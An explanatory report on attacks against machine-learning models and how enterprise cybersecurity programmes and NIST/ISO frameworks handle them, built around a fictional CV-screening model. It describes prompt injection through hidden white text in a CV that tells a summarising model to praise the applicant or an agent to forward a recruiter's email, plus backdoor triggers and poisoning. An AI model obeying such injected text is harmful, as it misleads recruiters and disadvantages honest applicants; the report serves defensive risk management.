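# Managing attacks on machine-learning models within an enterprise cybersecurity programme

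## Attacks on learned models and the programmes that manage cyber risk

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learned models and defences against them. A learned model gets its behaviour from data, which allows attacks that do not work on ordinary software. People who control part of the data, or who can send the finished model enough inputs, may be able to make it give wrong answers or disclose information its owner meant to keep secret.

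Companies use machine-learning models to screen job applicants, flag suspicious payments and filter email. Large companies usually also run an enterprise cybersecurity programme, which is a routine for listing their systems, judging what could go wrong with them, putting safeguards in place and checking that the safeguards work. These programmes developed around ordinary software, and the people who run them use different terms from the people who study attacks on models.

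A recurring example in this report is a fictional employer that receives 40,000 job applications a year. A model gives each CV a score between 0 and 1, and recruiters read only those that score 0.6 or more.

### What a trained model is

A model in this sense is a function f that turns an input x into an output f(x). Here x is a list of numbers describing a CV, and the output is a decision: pass the CV to a recruiter, or don't. No programmer writes the rule. Engineers choose a general form with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters θ, and a training program searches for the values that best fit past examples. If the examples are (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), where yᵢ is the right answer for xᵢ, training looks for the θ that minimises

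(1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where L, the loss, measures how far an output lies from the right answer.

A toy version is small enough to attack by hand. Suppose the model uses only a candidate's years of relevant experience and the number of skills from the job advert that the CV lists. Training has produced the formula z = −3 + 0.4 × years + 0.5 × skills, and the score is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A candidate with three years and three skills gets z = −0.3 and a score of 0.43, so no recruiter reads the CV. Real models have anything from dozens to billions of parameters, but they are also functions fitted to data.

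The employer's model is predictive, meaning that it sorts or scores inputs. Generative models produce new text or images. The best-known kind is the large language model, which continues a piece of text.

### Five kinds of attack

**Evasion** means changing an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. The attacker looks for a small change d such that f(x + d) differs from f(x), although a person would judge the two inputs alike. The candidate above could add two skills from the advert that he does not have. That raises z to 0.7 and the score to 0.67, so the CV now goes to a recruiter. One false skill would have raised the score only to 0.55. The meaning of "small" depends on the data. For images, researchers usually limit the size of d so that viewers don't notice the change. Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so the change has to preserve the meaning instead.

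How hard it is to find d depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker, who knows the model's parameters, can calculate a good d directly. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, and so has to search for one. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard taxonomy of these attacks, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A job applicant seldom gets that many tries. He could instead train a substitute model and hope that whatever fools it also fools the employer's, which happens often enough that researchers have a name for it, transferability.

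Attackers outside the laboratory may use simpler methods. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose work the taxonomy summarises, examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

**Poisoning** happens earlier, during training. The attacker corrupts the training data or the model's parameters so that the model misbehaves. If the employer retrains its model each year on records of past hires, a dishonest recruitment agency could add false records of success to raise the scores of its own candidates. Some poisoning ruins the whole model, while targeted poisoning changes the result for a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until an input contains the attacker's trigger, such as an odd phrase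 in the CV.

According to *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a set of slides on the same work, attacks on generative models can involve only about 0.001% of the training data, or ten records in a million. The attacker does not always need to break in, either. Around the time of Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to shift Google's Gmail filter, which Google kept updating on newly received mail.

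**Model extraction** is copying a model, or learning its workings, by querying it. A competitor of the model's vendor might do this through a trial account. Extracting the toy model takes three made-up CVs. The first has no experience and no skills, the second has one year and no skills, and the third has no experience and one skill. The model scores them 0.047, 0.069 and 0.076, which correspond to z values of about −3, −2.6 and −2.5. Subtracting the first z value from each of the others gives the weights, 0.4 and 0.5, so the competitor now has the whole model.

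Larger models are harder to extract. Vassilev and colleagues cite results that exact extraction is impossible in general, and that even producing a functionally equivalent copy can be computationally prohibitive. However, an attacker often needs only a substitute that does the job about as well. Extraction also tends to be a step towards another attack, since an attacker with a good copy can plan evasion almost as if they could inspect the original.

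**Membership inference** is an attack that tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. For example, a manager could run an employee's CV through another employer's model to try to find out whether she had applied there. The attack works because a model usually fits the records it trained on more closely than new ones. In the simplest version, which the taxonomy credits to Yeom and colleagues, the attacker computes the loss on the record and guesses, sometimes wrongly, that it was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples.

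In **prompt injection**, an attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads, to make the model follow them. If the employer also uses a language model to summarise each CV, an applicant could add a line in white letters on a white page telling the model to describe him as the strongest candidate. The attack is possible because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form.

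They call the attack direct when the attacker is the system's main user, and indirect when the instructions arrive in a document or web page from someone else. The CV is an indirect case, since the recruiter is the user and may well be the victim. The attack could do more harm if the model works as an agent, meaning it can act through tools. An injected line could then make it forward the recruiter's email as well as write a flattering summary.

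### What each attack violates, and the NIST codes

Security specialists group attacks by which of three properties they harm. Integrity means that a system gives the outputs it should, availability means that people can use it when they need it, and confidentiality means that secrets stay secret.

| Attack | Property violated | Main codes in the NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Integrity | .022; black-box form .025 |
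| Poisoning | Integrity or availability; in generative systems sometimes confidentiality | Data .013, backdoor .023, targeted .024; model .011, .026 and .051 |
| Model extraction | Confidentiality (of the model) | .031 |
| Membership inference | Confidentiality (of the training data) | .033 |
| Prompt injection | Any of the three | Direct .018; indirect .015 |

The codes come from the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025 as NIST AI 100-2 E2025. It classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The capabilities are probably the most useful part for a company. A backdoor attack, for instance, usually requires control over some training data and a later input. The employer can therefore ask who can add records to its hiring history, and which of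 those people also submit CVs.

Each code starts with NISTAML, followed by two digits that normally stand for the attacker's goal: .01 for availability, .02 for integrity, .03 for privacy and .04 for misuse. The .05 group covers attacks through the supply chain. A third digit identifies the attack, so NISTAML.033 is membership inference, in the privacy group. "Privacy" here covers what a security department would call confidentiality. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers in this field have tended to use the word for both stolen models and exposed training data. They add misuse as a goal for generative systems, where a user may try to get round the owner's restrictions on outputs.

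An attack's code number does not reliably show which property the attack violates. Direct prompt injection has the code .018, which suggests availability, but the index lists it under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. Clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker supplies training examples but cannot choose their labels, is .012 and appears under both availability and integrity. Two codes for availability attacks by indirect injection, .016 and .017, appear in the body of the document but not in the index. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the document by Vassilev and colleagues has also carried a notice of an error on one of the index pages. It is therefore safer to record the violated property next to the code than to infer it from the digits.

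Even so, the codes are worth using. Vassilev says the index is meant to let people refer precisely to attacks and mitigations, and to help firms that build compliance-checking products. The code "NISTAML.022" in a risk register means the same thing to an auditor, a supplier and a researcher. The taxonomy does not recommend how much risk a company should tolerate.

### The programme as a cycle

An enterprise programme begins with an asset register, a list of the hardware, software, data and outside services that the organisation depends on. The organisation then carries out a risk assessment, estimating what could happen to each important asset, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Many companies rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two, so a risk with likelihood 3 and impact 4 scores 12 out of 25.

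The organisation next decides what to do about each risk. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (2024) lists four options for a negative risk: mitigate it, transfer it (by insurance, for example), avoid it or accept it. To mitigate a risk, the organisation chooses controls, which are technical or organisational safeguards that it commits to, assigns to an owner and checks. Examples include multi-factor login and a rule that two people must approve a payment.

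Testing shows whether a control works. When something gets past the controls, staff respond to the incident by containing the damage, finding the cause, notifying those they have to and restoring the service. Auditors compare what the organisation promised with what it did, using evidence such as a dated test report or a signed approval. Some risk, called residual risk, always remains after the controls are in place, and a named person has to accept or refuse it. The organisation uses the lessons from tests, incidents and audits in its next assessment.

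The word "cycle" simplifies things a little. In practice these activities overlap, and NIST advises organisations to address the functions of its framework concurrently.

### The general frameworks

Companies rarely design such a programme from scratch. ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for an information security management system, the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation assesses and treats its information risks. An organisation that claims conformity must meet every requirement in clauses 4 to 10 (ISO, 2022). BSI, the British standards body, notes that an organisation can also have its system audited and certified. Customers often ask for the certificate.

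The NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 lists outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Organisations choose how to achieve each outcome, such as "Inventories of software, services, and systems managed by the organization are maintained". NIST states that the functions also apply to artificial intelligence systems, so a company that follows the framework has no formal grounds for excluding its machine-learning models.

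NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls from which an organisation picks what it needs. Companion documents explain how to assess the controls and which set, or baseline, suits each level of risk. NIST (2025) issued Release 5.2.0 of the catalogue in August 2025, which focuses on software updates and patches. A separate NIST project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems COSAiS* (2025), is adapting the catalogue to AI.

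Two further frameworks deal specifically with AI. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, helps organisations manage the risks of AI systems in general. It covers seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, one of which is security and resilience. Others include safety, fairness and privacy. ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is the AI counterpart of ISO/IEC 27001. It sets requirements for an AI management system, and organisations can seek certification against it.

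### The life of an ordinary software flaw

The cycle is easiest to follow with the kind of problem it was built for. The employer's website uses a library, written by someone else, to read the PDF files that applicants upload. A security researcher discovers that a specially built PDF makes version 4.2.0 of the library run any code the sender likes. (The flaw is as invented as the employer.)

She reports it privately to the library's maintainers. They confirm it, and the flaw gets a number in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives everyone a shared way to refer to it. It also gets a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Under version 3.1, it rates 9.8, or critical, because an attacker can use it over the network with little difficulty, without a login or any action by a user, and because it seriously threatens confidentiality,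 integrity and availability. The score doesn't account for how much the affected server matters to the employer, which is for the employer's own risk assessment.

The maintainers publish version 4.2.1, which removes the fault. The employer's scanning tool compares the asset register with the public list and finds version 4.2.0 on two servers. The security team opens a ticket, names an owner and sets a deadline of seven days, the company's limit for critical flaws. The owner temporarily switches off PDF uploads and tries the new version on a test machine first. Testing is sensible because, as NIST warns, patches can bring new risks and disrupt operations if people manage them badly.

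The update goes onto the first server on the third day. Another program on the second server still needs the old version, so a manager accepts the residual risk by signing a one-month exception, on condition that uploads there stay off. Meanwhile, the team searches its logs for signs that anyone exploited the flaw before the patch and finds none. A month later, the second server has the new version too. The scanner no longer reports the flaw, the researcher's PDF does nothing on either machine, and the owner closes the ticket. At the next audit, the ticket, the exception and the two scans serve as evidence.

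The same routine works for ordinary flaws in machine-learning tools. Vassilev gives two examples of how a saved model can run an attacker's code when a program loads it: CVE-2022-29216 for TensorFlow and CVE-2019-6446 for the pickle file format. Both have CVE numbers, so a scanner can look for them. The weakness exploited by the candidate with two false skills lies in the CV model's parameters, where a scanner has nothing comparable to look for. Vassilev notes that model weights alone reveal nothing about how a model will behave, and calls them "meaningless to scan".

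## How often companies' models are attacked and how prepared companies are

Nobody knows how often attackers exploit weaknesses like the one in the CV model. The evidence consists of a few small surveys of people who build or protect models, a yearly IBM-sponsored study of data breaches, and reports of individual incidents. The IBM figures include many incidents that have little to do with machine learning. There is better evidence about how prepared companies are than about how often their models are attacked.

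### What practitioners report

For an early study, *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. In some organisations these were the same person. Twenty-two organisations said they did not secure their machine-learning systems, three said they did, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. The paper's introduction gives the number without the right tools as 25 out of 28, but the detailed findings and the table give 22 out of 25; both are nearly nine in ten. Only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it.

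The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt the organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model theft and only two chose adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted for evasion. These answers show what organisations feared and how ready they were, but not how often they were attacked. Ten of the 28 organisations were cybersecurity firms, which ought to be well prepared, and none were startups, so companies in general may have been less prepared in 2020 than the study suggests. The study is also now six years old, and its list of attacks didn't include prompt injection.

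*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) asked about attacks in an anonymous questionnaire, answered by 139 practitioners from organisations in at least 26 countries. Of these, 24 (17.3%) had seen someone circumvent an AI-based system or workflow. In their written answers, six of the 24 described data breaches, and four described other ordinary attacks, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Nine answers were empty or too vague to classify. The remaining five people, 3.6% of the full sample, described adversarial attacks, of which three were evasion and two were poisoning.

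Even the five reported cases are uncertain. Two of the evasion cases involved autonomous vehicles that misread images, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. In the third, which is close to this report's example, job seekers "spam to optimize their strategy for job search", in the respondent's words. In one of the poisoning cases, the respondent said little more than that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. In the other, a partner company's employees who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

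On the other hand, the count leaves out some cases that respondents mentioned elsewhere in the questionnaire. One respondent had watched users test different comments against abuse and spam filters and share what they learned so that others could get past the filters. This is black-box evasion, although the respondent mentioned it in answer to a question about membership inference.

Grosse and colleagues recruited the 139 respondents through their own contacts and through online communities, including one for users of a toolbox that tests models against attacks, so the respondents were probably more interested in the subject than most. Nine people declined to take part because they felt they knew too little or thought the topic irrelevant to their work. Even if the sample had been random, the 95% confidence interval around the 3.6% would run from about 1.5% to 8%. The figure is also the share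 of practitioners who had ever seen such an attack, not the share of companies that suffer one in a given year.

About half of the respondents (49.6%) rated the likelihood of an attack in the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17.2% rated it as high or very high.

Grosse and colleagues also looked at what predicts how well an organisation protects itself. They counted how many of seven mitigations each organisation had, such as documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response. They then fitted an ordinal regression, a statistical model for outcomes that come in ranked steps. Three things predicted a higher count:

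- The respondent had already seen a circumvention (p = 0.012).
- The respondent thought an attack was likely (p = 0.013).
- The organisation was further along in its use of AI, for example because it had had models in production for years (p = 0.004).

The p value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong if none existed. Company size did not predict the number of mitigations, which is a little surprising because large companies have more people to assign to the job.

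Because the survey was a single snapshot, the effect could run either way. Organisations may act once something has gone wrong, but an organisation with an incident response plan is also more likely to notice a circumvention. Most of the circumventions people described were not adversarial attacks, so the result may mainly reflect how companies react to security trouble in general.

Training seems to affect how much people worry about attacks. In the same survey, people who knew about adversarial machine learning were more concerned about individual attacks, and those with general knowledge of machine learning were more concerned about some of them. In an online survey reported in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) found that concern was associated with education and work experience in security, but not with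 a background in machine learning.

That split rests on 12 people, whom the researchers recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and on a message board for their university's alumni. The two security results have p values of 0.017 and 0.035, below the usual limit of 0.05. The two machine-learning results have p values of 0.101 and 0.056, the second just above the limit. The researchers ran six such tests, and a strict correction for that would lower the limit to about 0.008, which neither security result meets. The finding is plausible and would matter to a company where only data scientists look after the models, but it needs testing on a much larger sample.

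### IBM's figures on breached organisations

The largest numbers come from IBM's annual Cost of a Data Breach study. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews people at about 600 organisations that have had a data breach, and IBM sponsors the study and analyses and publishes the results. *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) was the first edition to ask about AI security.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
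|---|---|---|
| Breached organisations studied | 600 | 602 |
| When the breaches happened | March 2024 to February 2025 | March 2025 to February 2026 |
| Reported a breach involving their own AI models or applications | 13% | 21% |
| Of those, lacked proper AI access controls | 97% | 92% |
| Of all organisations, used access controls on AI models and data | no comparable figure | 40% |

IBM's public pages give only approximations of the 21% figure. The press release, *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), gives "more than 20%", and *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) gives "roughly one in five". The exact figure appears in two law firms' summaries, Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) and Alston & Bird's (2026). The 92% and 40% figures are on IBM's own page.

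These percentages cover only organisations that had already had a breach, so they don't mean that one company in five suffers an attack on its AI. If, for illustration, one company in ten had a data breach in a given year, 21% of breached companies would be about 2% of all companies.

The study also leaves out many attacks on models, because IBM defines a data breach as an event that potentially puts personal or confidential records at risk. The candidate who gets past the filter by adding two false skills to his CV exposes no records, so the study would not count such attacks, however common they were.

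However, the AI category covers much more than attacks on models. Baker Donelson says it includes the compromise of AI systems, training data or infrastructure. In the 2026 edition, the most common causes were compromised applications, plug-ins or APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data) and misconfigured cloud services, at 27% each. IBM concludes that many of these breaches came from weaknesses in the affected companies' wider systems rather than flaws in a particular model.

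The 13% in the 2025 edition, about 78 organisations, can be roughly broken down by type of incident. Of these organisations, 30% reported a supply-chain compromise, 24% model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's outputs), 21% evasion, 17% prompt injection and 15% poisoning. Respondents could choose more than one. About 16 organisations therefore reported evasion and about 12 reported poisoning, or 2.7% and 2% of the whole sample. These shares are about as small as those Grosse and colleagues found, although the two studies differed in their respondents and questions.

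The labels call for caution too.

The 15% and the 24% represent only about 12 and 19 organisations, and both figures are based on interviewees' own accounts. The study lists possible inaccurate answers as a limitation. For example, someone whose chatbot leaked customer data might well have picked "model inversion" without any evidence that an attacker had used that technique.

The rise from 13% to 21% is hard to interpret. Ponemon studies different organisations each year, and IBM states that the sampling is not scientific and that margins of error should not be applied to the results. Companies also used more AI in the second period, so there was more to attack. Another 8% of the organisations in the 2025 edition were unsure whether their breach had involved an AI security incident. If all of them had had one, the share would already have been 21% that year.

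AI access controls probably help prevent breaches, but the effect can't be measured from the figures in the 2026 edition. Of the 602 organisations in the sample, 21% (about 126) had an AI-related breach, and only 8% of those (about ten) had proper AI access controls. If 40% of the whole sample (241 organisations) used such controls, then about 4% of the organisations with controls had an AI-related breach, against 32% of those without. However, "proper" controls are a stricter test than having any, and an organisation that has just had a breach is unlikely to describe its controls as proper. Some organisations without controls may also have had little AI to protect.

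IBM also has a commercial interest in the subject, as the page with the 92% figure advertises Guardium, its data security product. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to the tables than to the headlines.

The study is more useful as evidence of preparedness. In the 2025 edition, 37% of organisations had AI governance policies, and 22% of those carried out adversarial testing, in which they attacked their own models to see what would happen. That is about 8% of the whole sample. IBM believes its sample leans towards organisations with mature security or privacy programmes, so the share among companies in general may be lower. The 2026 edition was the first to cover whether governance and security teams coordinated their work. Only 19% of organisations said they did, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026).

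### Attacks on the model and attacks on the software around it

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that programs use to send requests to different companies' language models. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), on Mozilla.ai's blog, puts LiteLLM's downloads at over 95 million a month.

 

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of its software were on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC before PyPI quarantined them. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, write in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that the company had worked with PyPI to delete both versions by 16:00. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* reports that the malicious code collected passwords and keys, including those for cloud services and databases, and sent them to the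 attackers' server.

LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it ran as part of its release process. Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the software, were safe because that image specifies the exact version of everything it installs.

The attackers did not need to know anything about machine learning. Trend Micro, a security company, found that the wider campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure and reached LiteLLM through developers' tools. LiteLLM was valuable to the attackers because services of its kind hold many keys in one place. For a company's security team, the incident resembles the PDF library flaw because the team has two bad version numbers to search for, a safe version to install and a list of passwords to change.

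Microsoft's Tay, a Twitter chatbot released in 2016, failed in a different way. Kakkad and colleagues recount that the bot learned from its conversations with other accounts. Users sent it abusive messages, it retrained on them, and within 24 hours it was posting harmful tweets. The users only had to talk to it, as Microsoft had invited them to do. The learning process had worked as designed on bad data, so there was no faulty version to replace.

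The sabotaged labelling that Grosse and colleagues heard about also exploited learned behaviour. The labellers had permission to edit the data, so access controls would not have stopped them. Someone would have had to check the labels, for example by giving the same items to two people and comparing their answers.

The surveys would count these cases in almost opposite ways. Grosse and colleagues classified the labelling sabotage as poisoning, but would classify the LiteLLM compromise as an ordinary security problem. In IBM's study, a company that lost customer records through LiteLLM could report a supply-chain incident involving AI, but the company with the sabotaged labels would be in the sample only if it had also had a data breach.

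### Attacks that nobody notices or reports

A company can only report the attacks it notices, and attacks on learned behaviour are easy to miss. When the candidate with two false skills uploads his CV, the server records a normal upload and a normal score of 0.67. If a recruiter later catches the lie, she will probably think of it as a dishonest CV, not an attack on a model. Extraction and membership inference can look like ordinary use because they consist of queries. Kumar and colleagues found that security engineers mostly could not detect or respond to attacks on machine-learning systems.

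Organisations often learn of ordinary breaches from outsiders. In IBM's 2025 sample, organisations' own security teams and tools found only half of the breaches, while well-meaning third parties identified 31% and attackers disclosed 19%. An attacker who wants a ransom has to contact the victim, but an applicant who has got past a filter, or a competitor who has copied a model, has good reason to keep quiet.

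Companies may also keep quiet about what they do find. One person Grosse and colleagues approached refused to take part because of confidentiality, and some of the nine unclassifiable answers may have been vague for the same reason.

Very different attack rates can produce the same survey result. Suppose, for illustration, that 24% of practitioners work with a model that someone has attacked, 30% of those notice, and half of those who notice report it in a survey. The survey result would be 3.6%. It would also be 3.6% if only 4% worked with an attacked model and 90% of them noticed and reported it, even though the true rate would be a sixth as high. Respondents can also mistake an ordinary error for an attack. The autonomous vehicles, for example, may simply have misread an image.

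Kumar and colleagues called in 2020 for a searchable public list of attacks on machine learning, and MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, now maintains one called ATLAS. Such a list is useful for learning how attacks work, but it can't show how often they happen, because nobody knows how many models in use had no incident or had one that went unnoticed.

Existing evidence shows that people attack models' learned behaviour outside the laboratory, sometimes with no technical skill. But companies can't use it to estimate an annual probability of attack for their risk registers, or to tell whether these attacks are becoming more common.

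A better approach is to look at what people send to a model. Apruzzese and colleagues did this with a sample of phishing pages and found that about 2% were adversarial examples. The sample included only pages the detector was unsure about, so the figure misses any attack that fooled the detector completely, but it doesn't depend on victims noticing attacks. The employer could do something similar by taking 200 CVs that scored just above 0.6, searching them for hidden text and checking the listed skills at interview. This would give a rough estimate for the employer's own model and applicants.

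## Why management frameworks treat the risk as a technical edge case

Most companies do little about attacks on their models, partly because the usual routine for handling flaws doesn't fit a learned model very well. Other reasons are the way frameworks, departments and suppliers divide the work, and the shortage of recorded incidents. There is also a reasonable argument that companies are right to give most of these attacks a low priority.

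### Weaknesses without a patch

A new version of the PDF library removed the flaw, and the owner closed the ticket. Suppose someone opens a similar ticket for the CV model because of the candidate who got through with two false skills.

An engineer could cut the weight on skills from 0.5 to 0.2, but this would move the weakness from skills to experience and make the model worse at selecting candidates. The false CV would then score 0.31 and fail. So would the CV of an honest candidate with three years' experience and five real skills, because the model receives the same numbers for both people. The dishonest candidate could drop the false skills, claim eight years of experience instead and score 0.69.

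A real repair would mean retraining the model rather than changing one number by hand, but it would still be difficult. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) summarises a July 2022 workshop of security, machine-learning and legal specialists. It concludes that "patching" a model may require expensive retraining or may not be feasible at all, and that the retrained model may do worse on ordinary inputs. NIST staff now take a similar view in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), writing that some vulnerabilities are inherent to a model or its training data.

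The earlier steps in the routine are awkward too. A scanner can look for a faulty library because the public list gives a product and its affected versions, but some companies update their models constantly with new data, so an attack or defence that works on one version may fail on the next. It can also be unclear whether there is a flaw to report. Musser and colleagues give the example of someone wearing sunglasses, which make facial recognition harder. The wearer might be attacking the system or just shielding their eyes from the sun. The employer has the same problem with a candidate who rewrites an honest CV to use the exact words of the advert, as many career advisers recommend.

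No test for these attacks is equivalent to the clean scan that closed the PDF ticket. Adversarial examples may come from the same distribution as the training data, which makes them hard to detect, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations*. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system behaves as it should, costs too much for wide use on these models. The employer can test whether particular attacks fail but can't show that all of them will.

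Musser and colleagues expected companies to respond by leaving systems with known weaknesses online and reducing the harm instead of removing the cause. That may be sensible, but it conflicts with a programme that allows seven days to fix critical flaws. A ticket for the CV model would stay overdue. If managers judge the security team by how many tickets it closes, the team has a reason not to open a ticket for the model.

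Models differ from ordinary software here only in degree. Companies also run old programs they can't update, and they sign exceptions for them, as the employer did for its second server. That exception lasted a month, but an exception for a model might have to last as long as the model does.

### Gaps between the frameworks

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework refers readers to NIST's cybersecurity frameworks for details on managing cybersecurity risk. The draft Cyber AI Profile, which applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI, in turn puts "considerations beyond cybersecurity" outside its scope. Both decisions are reasonable, since they save NIST from duplicating guidance.

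Problems arise when an attack has a security cause but another kind of effect. Suppose the dishonest recruitment agency poisons the employer's hiring records, and the retrained model then favours the agency's candidates. A team working from the profile would look for the corrupted data, but the profile's guidance would not cover the unfairness to other applicants. A team working from the AI Risk Management Framework would consider the unfairness but might assume that the security department had dealt with the agency. A company can avoid this by using both documents together, but someone has to be responsible for doing so.

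The profile covers attacks on models, so it will narrow the gap when NIST finishes it. NIST's *AI Research* page on security and resilience, updated in August 2026, states that existing frameworks cannot comprehensively address evasion, model extraction or membership inference. However, existing measures such as access controls and logging already help against some of these attacks.

The two ISO standards divide the subject along similar lines. Under ISO/IEC 27001, an organisation assesses risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information. When the candidate uploads his false CV, nobody steals or alters a record, so an assessor could fairly conclude that no information was compromised. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation assesses the risks of its AI systems, including their effects on people, so harm to the honest candidates who lose out would count. A company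 can include evasion under either standard, but both leave it to identify its own risks, so it could hold both certificates without anyone having considered evasion.

Practitioners have mostly asked for connections between existing frameworks rather than a new one. According to slides for an April workshop (NIST, 2025), commenters wanted NIST to extend the existing frameworks to AI-specific risks and to produce crosswalks, which are tables showing how the concepts and requirements of one framework relate to those of another.

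### Three departments with different ideas of harm

In a typical large company, data scientists own the model, security staff own the controls and compliance staff deal with the law. All three might come across the poisoned hiring records. The data scientists would see the model's predictions get worse and might blame a change in the job market. The security team would see an approved supplier uploading files with a valid password. The compliance staff might notice that the model was rejecting more applicants from one group and start looking into discrimination. Each department would have part of the evidence, but none would have an obvious reason to call it an attack.

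They also differ on who the victim is. Tuovinen and Halunen, in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?* (2024), reviewed several well-known guides to AI ethics and found that they treat security mainly as a duty to the people a system affects. A company that uses the system would traditionally think first of protecting its own assets. For the employer's security team, a false CV that reaches a recruiter wastes a few minutes of her time, but an honest candidate who doesn't get the interview as a result could miss out on a job.

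Giving the whole subject to the security team wouldn't solve this, because most security staff lack the skills to assess a model's weaknesses. Musser and colleagues warn companies against reassigning an existing team without training and resources. They also warn against leaving security to a separate team of specialists, because decisions made early in a model's development can be hard to reverse. Security staff and model developers would need to work together, but few organisations in IBM's 2026 study coordinated even their governance and security teams.

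### A likelihood nobody can estimate

A risk register has a column for likelihood, and people usually fill it in from past incidents. For attacks on models there are few to go on. In November 2023, Tuovinen and Halunen searched six public databases of AI failures and cyber incidents. They wanted reliably reported cases in which someone deliberately exploited a weakness in the AI part of a system and caused real harm. They found six:

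- Twitter users taught Microsoft's Tay to post hate speech.
- People spread COVID-19 disinformation on Facebook by making small changes to posts so that its filter missed them.
- Twitter users hijacked a bot called remoteli.io by prompt injection.
- A coordinated group got a suicide video past TikTok's moderation by uploading many versions of it.
- Fraudsters fooled the facial recognition in a Chinese local government's tax system and made $77 million from false invoices.
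- Attackers put malicious code into a package that PyTorch, a machine-learning library, depended on.

The PyTorch case, which resembles the LiteLLM compromise, looks out of place because the weakness was in the software supply chain, not in a model. Another 27 incidents only partly met the criteria, mostly because they were demonstrations by people who meant no harm, and eight lacked the details needed to decide.

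The databases are part of the problem. Only one of the six was dedicated to AI vulnerabilities, and it had fewer than 50 entries at the time, some of them duplicates and one containing only placeholder text. Attacks on AI were hard to pick out in the general cybersecurity databases. Tuovinen and Halunen took their result to mean that attacks on AI were probably a small problem, but accepted that they had missed some cases. Their search is also three years old, and companies have since connected language models to far more of their systems.

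A short record of incidents can greatly lower a risk score. Suppose the employer's scale defines a likelihood of 1 as "no known case in our industry" and 4 as "expected this year". Poisoning of the hiring records, with an impact of 4, would score 4 out of 25 at the lower likelihood and 16 at the higher. Nobody at the company has heard of a case, so the risk scores 4. A risk with that score gets no budget for monitoring, so the company is unlikely to find a case next year either, and the score stays the same.

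Companies could break this circle by telling each other what they see, but they seldom do. Participants at the workshop that Musser and colleagues describe said they would benefit from regularly sharing information, but that bureaucracy, policy and culture stood in the way.

### Trust in suppliers

Many companies buy their models, or build them from third-party components, and assume that the supplier has dealt with security. In Kumar and colleagues' 2020 interviews, security staff tended to think that the well-known machine-learning platforms already resisted adversarial attacks, and some organisations left protection to whoever ran their machine-learning service.

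With ordinary software, relying on the supplier to fix flaws is often reasonable. The maintainers of a PDF library, for example, can fix a flaw once, and every customer can install the fix. This approach is less reliable for models. According to Musser and colleagues, most machine-learning libraries prepare images for a model with default functions that are vulnerable to evasion. Safer functions exist, but a model trained with the defaults can't easily switch to them without substantial retraining. A company that buys the finished model is therefore left with the developer's choice of functions, and may not know about it.

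The supplier also lacks some of the information needed to assess the risk. Tuovinen and Halunen point out that whether an attacker can exploit a failure depends on how people use the system. The supplier of the CV model doesn't know that the employer rejects everyone who scores below 0.6 without human review, or that a recruitment agency can add to the hiring records. Only the employer can assess those risks, but it may believe it has paid someone else to do so.

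### The case for a low priority

The low priority given to these attacks may partly be good judgement, although so far it looks like a mistake that several arrangements help to produce. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that security practitioners have neglected adversarial machine learning for that reason. Many attacks in research papers depend on gradients, which are calculations that show which small changes to an input will affect the model's output most.

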